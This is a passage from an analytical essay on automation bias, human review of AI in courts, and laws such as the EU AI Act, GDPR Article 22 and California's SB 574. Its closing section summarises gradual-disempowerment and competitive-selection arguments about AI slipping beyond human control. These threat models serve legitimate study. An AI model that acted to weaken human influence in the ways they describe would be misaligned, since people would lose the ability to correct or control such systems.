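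News organisations around the world repeated the claims, but much of their coverage relies on the same interviews. Fortune (2024) notes that +972 had shared its accounts with the Guardian before publication, so the Guardian's report is not independent confirmation. The six officers are a serious source. They had first-hand experience and little to gain from describing their own involvement. But they were anonymous, and their testimony can't establish how long the average review took across the whole army. An investigator with access to the system's logs could measure how long officers kept each record open and how many names they rejected.

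Robodebt's victims received letters and could challenge the debts at a tribunal. Privacy International says that migrants are not told when IPIC has processed their data, so outsiders had to request documents to learn about it. A person on a target list gets no warning and cannot appeal, and the public learned of Lavender only because officers talked to a journalist.

Abraham's sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped producing junior targets in bulk for strikes on homes, partly because of American pressure. Most homes in Gaza were by then damaged or destroyed, which also made software that linked people to addresses less useful. The reported change reduced the number of names officers had to approve but did not require them to spend longer on each one.

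## Experiments on whether people keep checking a reliable machine

The Israeli officer B. recalled that he and his colleagues checked Lavender's targets more at first, before they came to rely on it. Experiments can test whether people commonly check a machine less once they rely on it. Researchers can plant a known number of errors in the machine's output and count how many of them people catch, which is rarely possible in a real court or army. The earliest of these experiments used simple flight simulators.

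### Watching a computer watch the gauges

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer monitored the gauges and corrected faults. When the computer missed a fault, the participant had to step in.

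*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail what appears to be the first of the study's two experiments, which had 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. If the computer caught a fault, a red light came on and the computer fixed it. If it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and only a drifting pointer showed the fault. The participants knew that the computer was not completely reliable.

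For some participants, the computer caught a constant share of the faults, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For the others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. People with the computer whose reliability varied were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the constant one caught far fewer. Both groups had been about equally good at spotting faults when they did the whole job by hand.

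Whether the constant computer caught 14 faults or 9 made no significant difference. People seem to have relaxed because the computer was predictable, even when it missed nearly half the faults. The experiment does not establish the popular version of the finding, that better machines make people careless. But with only 24 people divided among the conditions, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect of reliability.

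Complacency also depended on what else people had to do. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability varied or not. According to the 1992 account, the experimenters had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so participants who neglected the gauges were partly following instructions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, also concludes that complacency occurs when several tasks compete for attention. It reports that experts as well as beginners become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

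A judge reading one draft judgment is like the participants who had a single task. But a judge in Shenzhen with 744 cases a year also has the next file to think about, and we can't tell from these experiments whether a pile of waiting files distracts people as much as a fuel gauge does.

### When the machine gives the wrong instruction

The idea of automation bias draws heavily on an experiment published in 1999 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a flight simulator, half of them with an aid that alerted them when something needed attention and told them what to do. Across 100 events, the aid failed to alert them six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right.

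Students with the aid made errors of omission, missing 41% of the six events it did not flag, while students without the aid missed only 3%. Students with the aid also made errors of commission, following its wrong instructions 65% of the time even though the instruments in front of them contradicted it. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one.

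A court's software could cause both kinds of error. If it fails to flag that a debt is too old, a clerk may not check the date. If it says the debt is valid, she may accept that even though the date is in front of her.

The aid still improved the students' overall results, as the table shows. The middle row comes from subtracting the other figures in Skitka's report.

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
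|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events where the aid failed | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about 6. The aid would have done more harm than good if each of those six mistakes had mattered twice as much as an ordinary mistake. An undetected engine fire matters far more to a pilot than a late radio call, so the overall score is a poor measure of safety.

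On average, the students thought the aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Even though they underestimated its accuracy, they followed most of its wrong instructions. So if a judge says she is sceptical of her court's software, even sincerely, that is weak evidence that she checks it.

Professionals made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine because of a false fire warning. Experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Afterwards, the pilots said the warning alone was not enough to justify a shutdown. Since they already knew the right procedure, more training in it might not have helped much.

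### Recruiters with a better system made less effort

The cockpit studies did not establish whether people check a machine less when it is more accurate. Dell'Acqua tested this with recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, starting with a simple mathematical model.

In the model, a recruiter sees a machine's assessment of a candidate. She can act on it or make the effort to check, which always gives her the right answer. If *p* is her chance of being right without checking and *C* is the effort of checking, measured on the same scale, she checks only when *p* < 1 − *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.1. If a mediocre machine leaves her 80% sure, she checks and gets the case right. If a better machine leaves her 95% sure, she doesn't check, and she gets one such case in twenty wrong.

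Skipping the check is rational for the recruiter in this model, because she saves effort and any mistake she makes harms the candidate. A judge is in a similar position, except that her mistake may put someone in prison for several months.

To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and gave each of them 44 job applications. They had to pick out candidates with good mathematical ability, and he checked their choices against the candidates' real test scores. He randomly assigned each recruiter to get either no advice or advice from a system that was right 75%, 85% or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their system was and could earn a bonus for accurate choices.

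Recruiters with the 85% system spent less time on each application than those with the 75% system. They also assessed candidates less accurately, but this difference was statistically significant only on a ten-point measure that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, not on the choice of whether to interview someone. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a good system reduces effort than that it worsens decisions.

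Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with any of the three AI systems did better on average than those with none. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a book by Ethan Mollick which says that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Dell'Acqua's results contradict the comparison with no AI.

### How a better system could leave more errors

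Suppose a court's software drafts decisions in 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. Reviewers know it makes mistakes, so they read carefully and catch 90%, which leaves 10 errors. The court then buys a better system that gets 30 wrong. Reviewers come to trust it and catch 30% of its errors, or nine, which leaves 21.

| | Old system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 30 |
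| Share that reviewers catch | 90% | 30% |
| Errors left | 10 | 21 |

The number of errors left is the number of wrong drafts multiplied by the share that reviewers miss. With the better system, reviewers would have to catch more than two thirds of the errors (20 of 30) for the court to be better off than before.

Reviewers might check less carefully because they would rarely find an error. A reviewer who reads 20 drafts a day would find almost two errors a day with the old system, but less than one a week with the new one. Managers might also draw the wrong conclusion, because they would see corrections fall from 90 to nine, and only part of that fall would come from better drafts. To find the 21 uncorrected errors, they would need someone to redo a sample of cases without the software.

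The percentages are invented, and a fall from 90% to 30% is steep. Dell'Acqua found a much weaker version of this pattern, and the 1992 experiment found that the level of reliability had no effect. The example also leaves out correct drafts that reviewers wrongly change. If a better system leads reviewers to leave more of those drafts alone, the final decisions may still be more accurate overall.

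### Language models and legal work

There is still little evidence on how people check language models in legal work. The law students who reviewed debt files in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes in a session of up to two hours. In the 1993 cockpit study, complacency appeared after about 20 minutes, so the students had plenty of time to become careless. But they had only one task, and the cockpit participants also stayed alert when they had only one. Court staff who also have to answer the telephone and deal with a queue might do worse.

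The quiz teams described earlier were most easily misled when the AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. Agreement between two models is reassuring only if they don't make the same mistakes. A judge who asks a second chatbot to confirm the first one's answer may therefore become more confident than she should.

Evidence on judges is even more limited. Liu and Li's experiment with real judges had mixed results, and the Pakistani trial followed judges for months but didn't measure whether they caught the assistant's errors.

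### Does the reviewer lose the skill to check?

Deskilling is potentially worse than complacency, because a complacent reviewer could still catch an error if she looked for it, while a reviewer who has lost the skill might look and miss it.

In the 2025 Polish colonoscopy study, the share of patients in whom endoscopists found growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth. The doctors worked without AI in both sets of examinations, so they can't have been leaving the search to the machine. They may have lost some skill, or they may have become used to the AI's prompts and searched less actively without them.

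But the comparison is between two periods, and other things may have changed between them. If doctors used AI for the patients most likely to have growths, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer growths to find. A heavier workload in the later period could also have lowered the detection rate. Random assignment would have addressed both problems. Since the prospective trial mentioned earlier found no change in skill, deskilling in colonoscopy is a plausible risk but not yet an established effect.

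Courts don't have a figure like the detection rate, so a judge's loss of skill would be harder to notice. Courts could ask judges to write an occasional ruling without AI and have colleagues grade it without knowing how much AI the writer normally uses. If a court introduced its software in stages, as in Pakistan, it could compare early users with judges who were still waiting. Such a test would miss young lawyers who have always had AI, because it measures the loss of a skill they never acquired.

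Aviation Today suggests that pilots who sometimes switch off the computer and fly by hand will also monitor it better, but the article offers no test of this. The idea sounds sensible, and judges could do something similar by drafting every tenth judgment themselves.

### The opposite tendency

Some people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Dell'Acqua cites experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them make a mistake, but accept imperfect ones more readily if they can modify them slightly. By that logic, a judge who catches a chatbot inventing a precedent may refuse to use it again, while a colleague who has had no problems with it may stop checking its answers.

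Experience may strengthen this tendency. Experienced recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did better than novices with the 75% system because they were readier to think for themselves. They did worse than novices with the perfect system, since every departure from its advice was a mistake. American judges who often override risk scores could be correcting errors or introducing them.

Dell'Acqua's model implies that aversion to a machine improves decisions, because people who underrate the machine check it more, and the model assumes that checking always produces the right answer. But someone who distrusts a good system and replaces its advice with a hunch will do worse.

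Surveys and experiments about courts have had mixed results. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) review several in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*. In one, people thinking about a divorce trusted a human judge more than an algorithmic one. In another, 958 Dutch participants rated automated decisions in important judicial matters as more useful than those of human experts. In a third, mock jurors deferred to both human experts and AI, but more to the humans when they wanted a heavier sentence.

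Watamura and his co-authors then ran two experiments in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide the sentence. Participants read about a murder, such as one in which a wife strangled her violent husband in his sleep. They learned that a judge recommended prison and an AI system recommended a suspended sentence, or the other way round, and then gave their own view on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

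It made no significant difference which of the two had recommended prison, but the circumstances of the crime mattered a great deal. The average answer was 3.4 when the husband had been violent and 5.2 when he had merely been ill for a long time and his wife was fed up with him.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that people may defer to AI and to human judges equally, but their experiments can't distinguish equal influence from no influence, because the two recommendations always conflicted and no group decided without them. More than half of the participants failed questions about the story they had just read. The main analysis excluded them, leaving 787 people in one experiment and 860 in the other. The results are evidence against a strong preference for the human judge, but the experiments didn't test what jurors would do if the judge and the machine agreed and were both wrong.

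### Which remedies have worked?

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the machine can fail. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* reports that, in experiments with non-experts on a simulated medical task, a warning made people less likely to pick up the machine's bias. But all the students with the aid in Skitka's experiment had been told that it could fail, and they still followed 65% of its wrong instructions. A warning probably helps somewhat but doesn't solve the problem, and its effect may fade once people have seen it every day for a year.

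Planting errors is more promising, though the evidence is indirect. In the early cockpit study, people kept watching when the computer alternated between ten-minute periods of good and bad performance. A court could similarly put a false citation in an occasional draft and tell the judge at once if she missed it. The software would have to remove the error before anyone signed the judgment. But the computer in the study missed seven faults in each bad period, far more errors than a court could plant, so occasional false citations might not be enough to keep judges checking.

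Showing people how uncertain the machine is can change how hard they work. Dell'Acqua's recruiters knew their system's accuracy and made more effort when it was lower. But a judge who knows only that a system is 85% accurate overall can't tell which of its drafts are wrong. More specific information doesn't always help either, as the earlier experiment with explanations of the AI's advice showed.

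The most directly tested remedy is to make people decide before they see the advice, as Wu and Lin propose for China. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested it with 150 people in Spain. They read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a fictitious AI system's rating, which contradicted the evidence in the last case. Half gave their own rating before seeing the system's, and half gave it afterwards.

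Of the participants who judged the last case before seeing the AI's wrong rating, 66% got it right, compared with 37% of those who saw the rating first, so the wrong advice clearly did harm. Recording a first opinion did little to protect the final one. When the first group saw the rating and could reconsider, the share with the right answer fell to 43%, which was not significantly better than the other group's 34% at the same step.

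Few people fully accepted the wrong rating. In the group that judged first, 10 of 74 ended up agreeing with the machine, 32 kept to the evidence, and the other 32 settled on "medium", apparently as a compromise between the witnesses and the software. A "medium" probability of guilt is a bad result for a defendant whom every witness supports, so a study that counted only full agreement with the machine would have missed most of the harm.

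A larger experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, had a similar result. Even with very clear evidence, people who had seen the AI's wrong rating first rated the guilt of apparently innocent defendants 28 out of 100 on average, compared with 18 among those who hadn't. Once both groups had seen the AI's ratings, about 30% of each group were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

Other experiments gave more support to having people decide before they see the algorithm's answer. In one described by Agudo and colleagues, people estimated the risk that defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and were most accurate when they made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's. In another, about the ingredients of meals, people who chose first resisted wrong advice better, though not completely. The participants were not judges, who might defend a first opinion more stubbornly,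 whether it was right or wrong.

Agudo and colleagues also compare their results with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates prisoners' risk of reoffending in Catalonia. Officials there reportedly disagree with it just 3.2% of the time, although only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The sharp contrast with the laboratory results is hard to interpret because the 3.2% covers all of RisCanvi's ratings, including the correct ones, while the experiments counted agreement only when the machine was wrong.

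They suggest that a person should decide first and the AI should then give a second opinion, with another person or a committee settling any disagreement. The first opinion would be useful even if the person later changed her mind, because someone else could compare it with the AI's answer. In a court, this would mean paying a second judge to look at disputed cases, which would use up some of the time the software had saved.

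## Laws that reserve the decision for a human

In most of the experiments, people caught some of the machine's errors but missed many others. Yet laws on AI in court rely heavily on a human reviewer. They typically let software research, predict or draft as long as a person makes the decision, but they rarely specify how much work that person has to do. China's 2022 Opinions and the main European rules follow this pattern.

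### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act bans a few uses of AI and sets its strictest requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular case. Similar tools for arbitration can also fall into this class. A system like Shenzhen's would almost certainly count as high-risk if a European court bought it.

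The Act's preamble leaves out purely ancillary work that doesn't affect individual cases, such as removing names from judgments before publication. Article 6 adds broader exemptions, including for systems that do preparatory work or improve the result of an activity a person has already completed. A supplier might argue that a drafting model only improves a finished decision, because the judge has already chosen the winner. That argument should fail if the model supplies reasons the judge hadn't thought of. But the supplier makes the first assessment, which it must document, so a court may learn of the problem late.

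The classification also depends on a system's intended purpose, so it fits a tool built for courts better than a general chatbot that a judge chooses to use.

Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems. According to the copy published by the law firm activeMind.legal, suppliers must help the people overseeing a system stay alert to the danger of trusting its output too much or out of habit ("automation bias"). These people must also be able to disregard or reverse the output.

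Laws rarely name a psychological bias, and this duty is difficult to enforce. An inspector can check whether a warning appears on the screen, but not whether the judge had it in mind when deciding. Being aware of the bias may not help much either, as Skitka's flight experiment showed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's focus on suppliers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Suppliers can improve the warning, but they have no control over contextual causes such as a judge's caseload.

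Courts that use these systems have duties too. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to read the file, but the Act gives no figure.

Article 14's rule for certain biometric identification systems, such as face recognition, is much easier to check. Two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act human oversight* explains that it isn't enough for one person to confirm the match and another to countersign. The rule has exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do great damage.

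The high-risk duties don't bind courts yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in July an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. The National Law Review reported that month that the law postponed the first group of high-risk duties, including those for court systems, to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the consolidated text.

### When a score counts as the decision

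An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, a person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Criminal courts mostly come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

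The word "solely" seems to let an institution avoid the rule by putting an employee at the end of the process and calling the decision human. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency.

A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from the credit agency SCHUFA, and she asked the agency about the data behind it. SCHUFA said that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. But the German court handling the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise neither company would have to explain much, since the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency hadn't refused the loan.

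This test is better than asking whether a person signed, because it depends on how much the score affected the result. But the ruling concerned a private company's score and doesn't settle how the test applies to judges. In Dane County, showing judges the PSA raised their agreement with it from 70% to 76%, so they don't appear to have drawn strongly on it. Catalan officials reportedly disagree with RisCanvi's ratings only 3.2% of the time, which is closer to how the banks relied on the company's score.

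But agreement alone can't settle the question, because a court would also need to know what the officials would have decided without the rating. The institution that runs the software is best placed to find this out, but this test may give it a reason not to.

### Italy and California

Article 15 of Italy's Law 132 of 2025 says that when courts use AI, the judge must still make every decision on how to interpret and apply the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and what order to make. Until the AI Act is fully in force, the justice ministry has to authorise AI systems in the ordinary courts.

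The list of reserved decisions doesn't mention writing the reasons for a judgment. The appeal judges in Cagliari similarly held that evident AI drafting did not prove that the decision had been delegated. A judge who asks a chatbot who should win can therefore break the law, while one who has already decided for the claimant can comply with it by asking the chatbot for a paragraph explaining why, even though the two judgments might be identical.

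The version of SB 574 that California's Senate passed in January 2026 set rules for attorneys and arbitrators (Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 574*, 2026). The R Street Institute wrongly described that version as barring judges from delegating decisions.

Later versions of the bill covered judges. By June, it would have required them to disclose whether they or anyone helping them had relied on generative AI to research or draft a ruling. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) records an agreement to replace this requirement with a review of the state's existing standard for judges every two years. The final law requires the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts, to revisit the standard publicly and revise it as necessary, but includes neither the disclosure requirement nor the two-year schedule.

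The Assembly passed the bill by 75 votes to 0 on 31 August and the governor signed it on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), which reproduces the final text. Like most Californian laws, the bill will probably take effect on 1 January.

Under the existing standard, judges should take reasonable steps to verify AI material and consider whether to disclose it in content for the public. Attorneys now have a stricter duty to disclose their use of generative AI for every document they submit to a court. The Los Angeles court is testing an "AI clerk" for judges from a company called Learned Hand, and judges who use it to analyse a brief won't have to tell the attorney who submitted it.

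The legislature could have required judges to disclose AI use in research and reasoning while exempting trivial uses such as checking spelling. The exemption would have met one argument for sparing judges this duty, that losing parties might challenge rulings over such uses.

The final law bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. The American Arbitration Association, which opposed the bill, has an AI Arbitrator that makes a preliminary decision before a human reviews it. This appears to conflict with the ban. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded from an earlier version of the bill that arbitrations in California could not use the system. The law's section on arbitrators sets no penalty. It also covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to a simple formula for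 calculating damages, even if the arbitrator followed the formula every time.

| Rule | What the person must do | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Oversee the system and be able to reverse its output | Whether the system allows this |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | How strongly the decision draws on the score |
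| Italy's Law 132 | Decide on the law, facts, evidence and outcome | Very little, unless the judge leaves traces |
| SB 574, for arbitrators | Delegate no part of the decision-making | Very little, unless the arbitrator leaves traces |
| California's standard for judges | Take reasonable steps to verify AI material | Whether the citations are real |

### Does a required human change the outcome?

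Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people can't reliably do the oversight these policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable. Vendors and agencies can also avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause, since a human overseer was supposed to prevent it.

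Requiring a human reviewer can lead a court to adopt software it would otherwise reject. Suppose a court would never buy software that is wrong in 10% of cases. The vendor says that judges will catch nine in ten of the errors, leaving only 1% of decisions wrong, so the court buys it. If judges actually catch three in ten, 7% of decisions are wrong, and the court would probably have refused that error rate if it had known.

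Green's argument works whenever reviewers are worse than the institution assumed when it bought the software, so it doesn't require them to be useless. If his first point means that they are, it is too strong, since the law students in Los Angeles caught most of their assistant's mistakes.

Time pressure is one likely reason for the difference. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule", in a comment on Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts. Many judges also work on tight schedules.

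*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a related mistake, the "MABA-MABA trap", named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in the machine, add a human who is strong in that area and expect the strengths to combine. In a court, the software might be better at summarising 500 pages, and the judge better at noticing that a witness avoided a question. But the judge can't notice this from a summary that leaves out the evasive answer.

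One way to avoid the trap is to assign each task to either the software or the judge alone. Software could transcribe the hearing and anonymise the judgment, while the judge assesses the witnesses without its help. The court could then test the software separately. Legal research and summaries are harder to separate this way, because they shape what the judge later considers.

Other critics want to move part of the oversight away from the individual judge. In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) finds that overseeing a high-risk system is too big a task for judges alone if they must review each output and decide whether to follow it. Banks proposes another way to involve judges. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) calls for dedicated bodies that oversee judicial AI. Green would require an agency to publish its reasons for adopting an algorithm, and evidence that the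 planned human oversight works, before using it.

Having an oversight body check the software makes sense because a single judge sees too few cases to notice a pattern of errors. If the software misreads one kind of contract in 2% of cases, she may meet the error once a year, while an oversight body could find it by checking a thousand files. But judges are supposed to be independent, and a body that sees every case where a judge departs from the software's output could put pressure on judges who do so often. It would be safer to let the body inspect and suspend software but give it no say over individual rulings.

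### Minimal review can look fair enough

Public opinion may not push courts towards better oversight. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged the fairness of decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Each decision came from a human, an algorithm, or a human who made the final decision after reviewing an algorithm's recommendation.

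People generally considered the algorithm less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer, even one who did very little, removed this gap completely among white participants and conservatives but only partially among black liberals.

An earlier seminar abstract, the Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), explains that some participants read about a judge who conducted a thorough review and others about a judge who conducted a brief one. The second group knew the review was brief and still considered the procedure about as fair as a human court.

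The experiments measured how fair a procedure seemed to people with nothing at stake. Someone sent to prison after a two-minute review may feel differently. People may also care more when they can compare different levels of review. Langenbach's *How does computerization decision making affect perceptions fairness* describes earlier research on policing, school admissions and refugee placement, in which people preferred humans to remain highly involved.

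Still, courts have a clear incentive to keep human review short. If a court has 10,000 cases, a two-minute review of each takes about 333 hours and a 30-minute review takes 5,000. The difference is more than a year's full-time work for two judges. If the public considers both arrangements fair, the court has to justify the extra time by the errors it prevents, and few courts measure those. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a badly flawed algorithm seem legitimate.

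Giving reasons could also improve a court's image. *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) reports an experiment with 4,250 participants in which reasons made public decisions seem fairer. Reasons used to be some evidence that an official had thought about the case, because a person had to write them, but a language model can now write them in seconds.

A court president who cuts review time and sees no rise in complaints may sincerely conclude that the shorter reviews are good enough.

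### What a named judge still provides

The best defence of these laws is that a judge does more than catch the machine's errors. If a named judge issues the ruling, the losing party knows whose decision to appeal and whose reasons to challenge, and the judge can be disciplined for neglecting the case. *The fully automated court decision is an illusion* points out that Germany's constitution entrusts judging to natural persons, and that machines can't take personal responsibility.

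A judge can also refuse to issue an absurd order. Under Robodebt, often no official could stop a letter before it went out. Even a reviewer who catches only a third of the errors spares some people a wrong decision.

These are good arguments for keeping the judge, but the one about appeals is the weakest. A legislature can allow appeals against an automated decision, and Robodebt's victims won many individual cases at tribunals. The reasons given for a verdict also lose much of their value if the judge neither thought of them nor tested them. Responsibility is the benefit most closely tied to a human judge, but holding her responsible for a mistake is fair only if she had a real chance to find it. If a court gives her three minutes for a 55-page file and then disciplines her for missing a mistake on page 40, she is mainly protecting the court and its supplier from blame.

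A law can therefore reserve decisions for judges and still require evidence that they are able to make them.

### What a testable duty would contain

The first requirement would be enough time for each case. In Los Angeles, court staff spend about four minutes on a default judgment, while the researchers' auditors took 14. At 30,000 requests a year, the staff's pace takes 2,000 hours and the auditors' pace would take 7,000. A court could time careful reviewers on a sample of files and use the result to limit how many cases it assigns to each person. Nobody can force a judge to read for 14 minutes, but a limit would stop managers from assigning more cases than a judge has time to read.

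Courts should also log each time a judge overrides an AI system's output. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it doesn't specifically require a record of overrides. A useful log would contain the judge's first view, the system's proposal and the final decision. The override rate alone would mean little, because a judge might be rejecting only good advice. The log is meant to measure judges' independence, but it would discourage that independence if managers used it to question every judge who disagreed with the software.

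The most informative requirement would be regular audits in which an auditor plants mistakes in the software's output, gives reviewers the files, and counts how many mistakes they catch. The files would be realistic but fictional, so no litigant would be at risk. Some mistakes should be hard to spot, such as a misquoted witness, because a quick search is enough to catch an invented precedent.

Such audits need a fair number of errors. If one judge catches 12 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which is too wide a range to judge her by. If a whole court catches 120 of 200, the range narrows to about 53% to 67%. The audits would therefore be more useful for evaluating the court's system than any individual judge.

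The court would then need a pass mark. Let *h* be the share of cases that judges get wrong without the software, *e* the share the software gets wrong and *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch and correct. If reviewers leave the software's correct outputs alone, the combined arrangement is more accurate than judges working without it only if:

*e* × (1 − *c*) < *h*

If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and judges alone are wrong in 5%, reviewers must catch more than half of the software's errors to make the combined system more accurate than judges alone. They must catch more if they sometimes change correct outputs to wrong ones. To estimate *h* and *e*, someone would have to independently reread a sample of real cases, as the researchers did in Los Angeles. This would be difficult for prison sentences but feasible for expired time limits, misquoted testimony and invented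 precedents. A court that failed the test would have to improve the software, give its reviewers more time or stop using the system.

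## Whether reliance grows over time

A court's reviewers could catch enough of the software's errors this year but too few in three years, if they check its work less as they get used to it. People who worry about delegation often argue that a better system makes its users more confident, so they check less, find fewer errors, and become more confident still.

The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study made less effort when their system was more accurate, which is some evidence for the early steps. When people check fewer decisions, they find fewer errors, even if the system never improves.

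### How an error count can fall when nothing improves

Suppose a court's software proposes outcomes in 1,000 cases a year and gets 40 of them wrong. In the first year, staff review every case and find all 40 errors. In the second year, the court's president has them review a random quarter of the cases, and they find about 10. The software still gets 40 cases wrong, but the annual report shows a 75% fall in errors. Encouraged, she cuts the review to a tenth of the cases, and the count falls to about 4.

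| Share of cases reviewed | Errors found | Errors per 100 cases reviewed | Errors nobody corrects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40 | 4 | 0 |
| One in four | 10 | 4 | 30 |
| One in ten | 4 | 4 | 36 |

If the court reported errors per case reviewed, the president would see that nothing had improved. The rate would also reveal a decline in accuracy that the raw count hides. If the software got twice as many cases wrong, 80 in all, a review of one case in four would find about 20 errors, half the first year's count.

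The measured error rate is reliable only if staff pick cases at random and read each one as carefully as before. If they have become complacent and notice only half the errors, they will find 5 in 250 cases instead of 10. The measured rate will then fall from 4% to 2% even though the software is the same, and the court would need to plant errors in the files to discover why. Small samples also make changes hard to detect. Finding 10 errors in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 7%, so even a doubling of the error rate might not be obvious from one year's figures.

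Reliance can also fall, because a conspicuous mistake makes people check more. After a chatbot put errors into a Mississippi court order, the judge required a second clerk to check every draft. The argument for growing reliance therefore applies only where most errors stay hidden.

### Why a court may find it hard to go back

If a careful review takes 30 minutes, reviewing all 1,000 cases takes 500 hours and reviewing one in four takes 125. The court will probably fill the 375 hours it saves by giving the staff other work or assigning more cases to each judge. If someone later discovers the hidden errors, the court can't return to full review without hiring people or letting a backlog grow.

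An institution that delegates decisions to AI may struggle to find people who can do the work. The evidence that people lose skills after handing a task to AI is still thin, but a shortage could start before anyone loses a skill. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals stop investing in abilities that they expect AI to replace. For example, a law student who expects software to write judgments has less reason to practise writing them, and a court with the same expectation may train fewer clerks. If this leaves too few people who can write judgments, the court has a reason to buy the software.

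AI doesn't always reduce staffing, however. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. According to the British magazine Prospect, it has hired 55% more radiologists since the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. A court with a backlog might also keep all its judges and decide more cases. But careful checking takes time, and judges in Shenzhen had less time for each case as their caseloads rose.

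### Competition and gradual disempowerment

Some researchers extend the argument from single institutions to whole societies. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that companies will have to rely more on AI to stay competitive, and that those which use it best will dominate the market. He expects this competition to determine which AI systems spread, whether or not they are good for people, and warns that people may become too dependent on these systems to stop the process. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on this work, warns that AI could become embedded in society in ways that people can't reverse.

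Selection of this kind could affect courts without any AI system trying to gain power. Suppose one company sells drafting software that often warns of doubtful evidence, and another sells software that produces drafts without such warnings. A court under pressure to close cases may buy the second product because judges finish sooner with it. If other courts do the same, the more cautious product will disappear even if it led to better judgments.

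Kulveit and colleagues make the broadest version of the argument, which has six premises:

- Large systems such as economies and states broadly serve people's interests, but nothing guarantees this.
- People influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting, and also because the systems need human work and thought to function.
- If the systems come to need people less, people will lose influence of both kinds.
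- Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
- Problems in one system spread to others, as when a company uses its wealth to shape the law.
- If many systems drift away from human interests together, people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence what happens.

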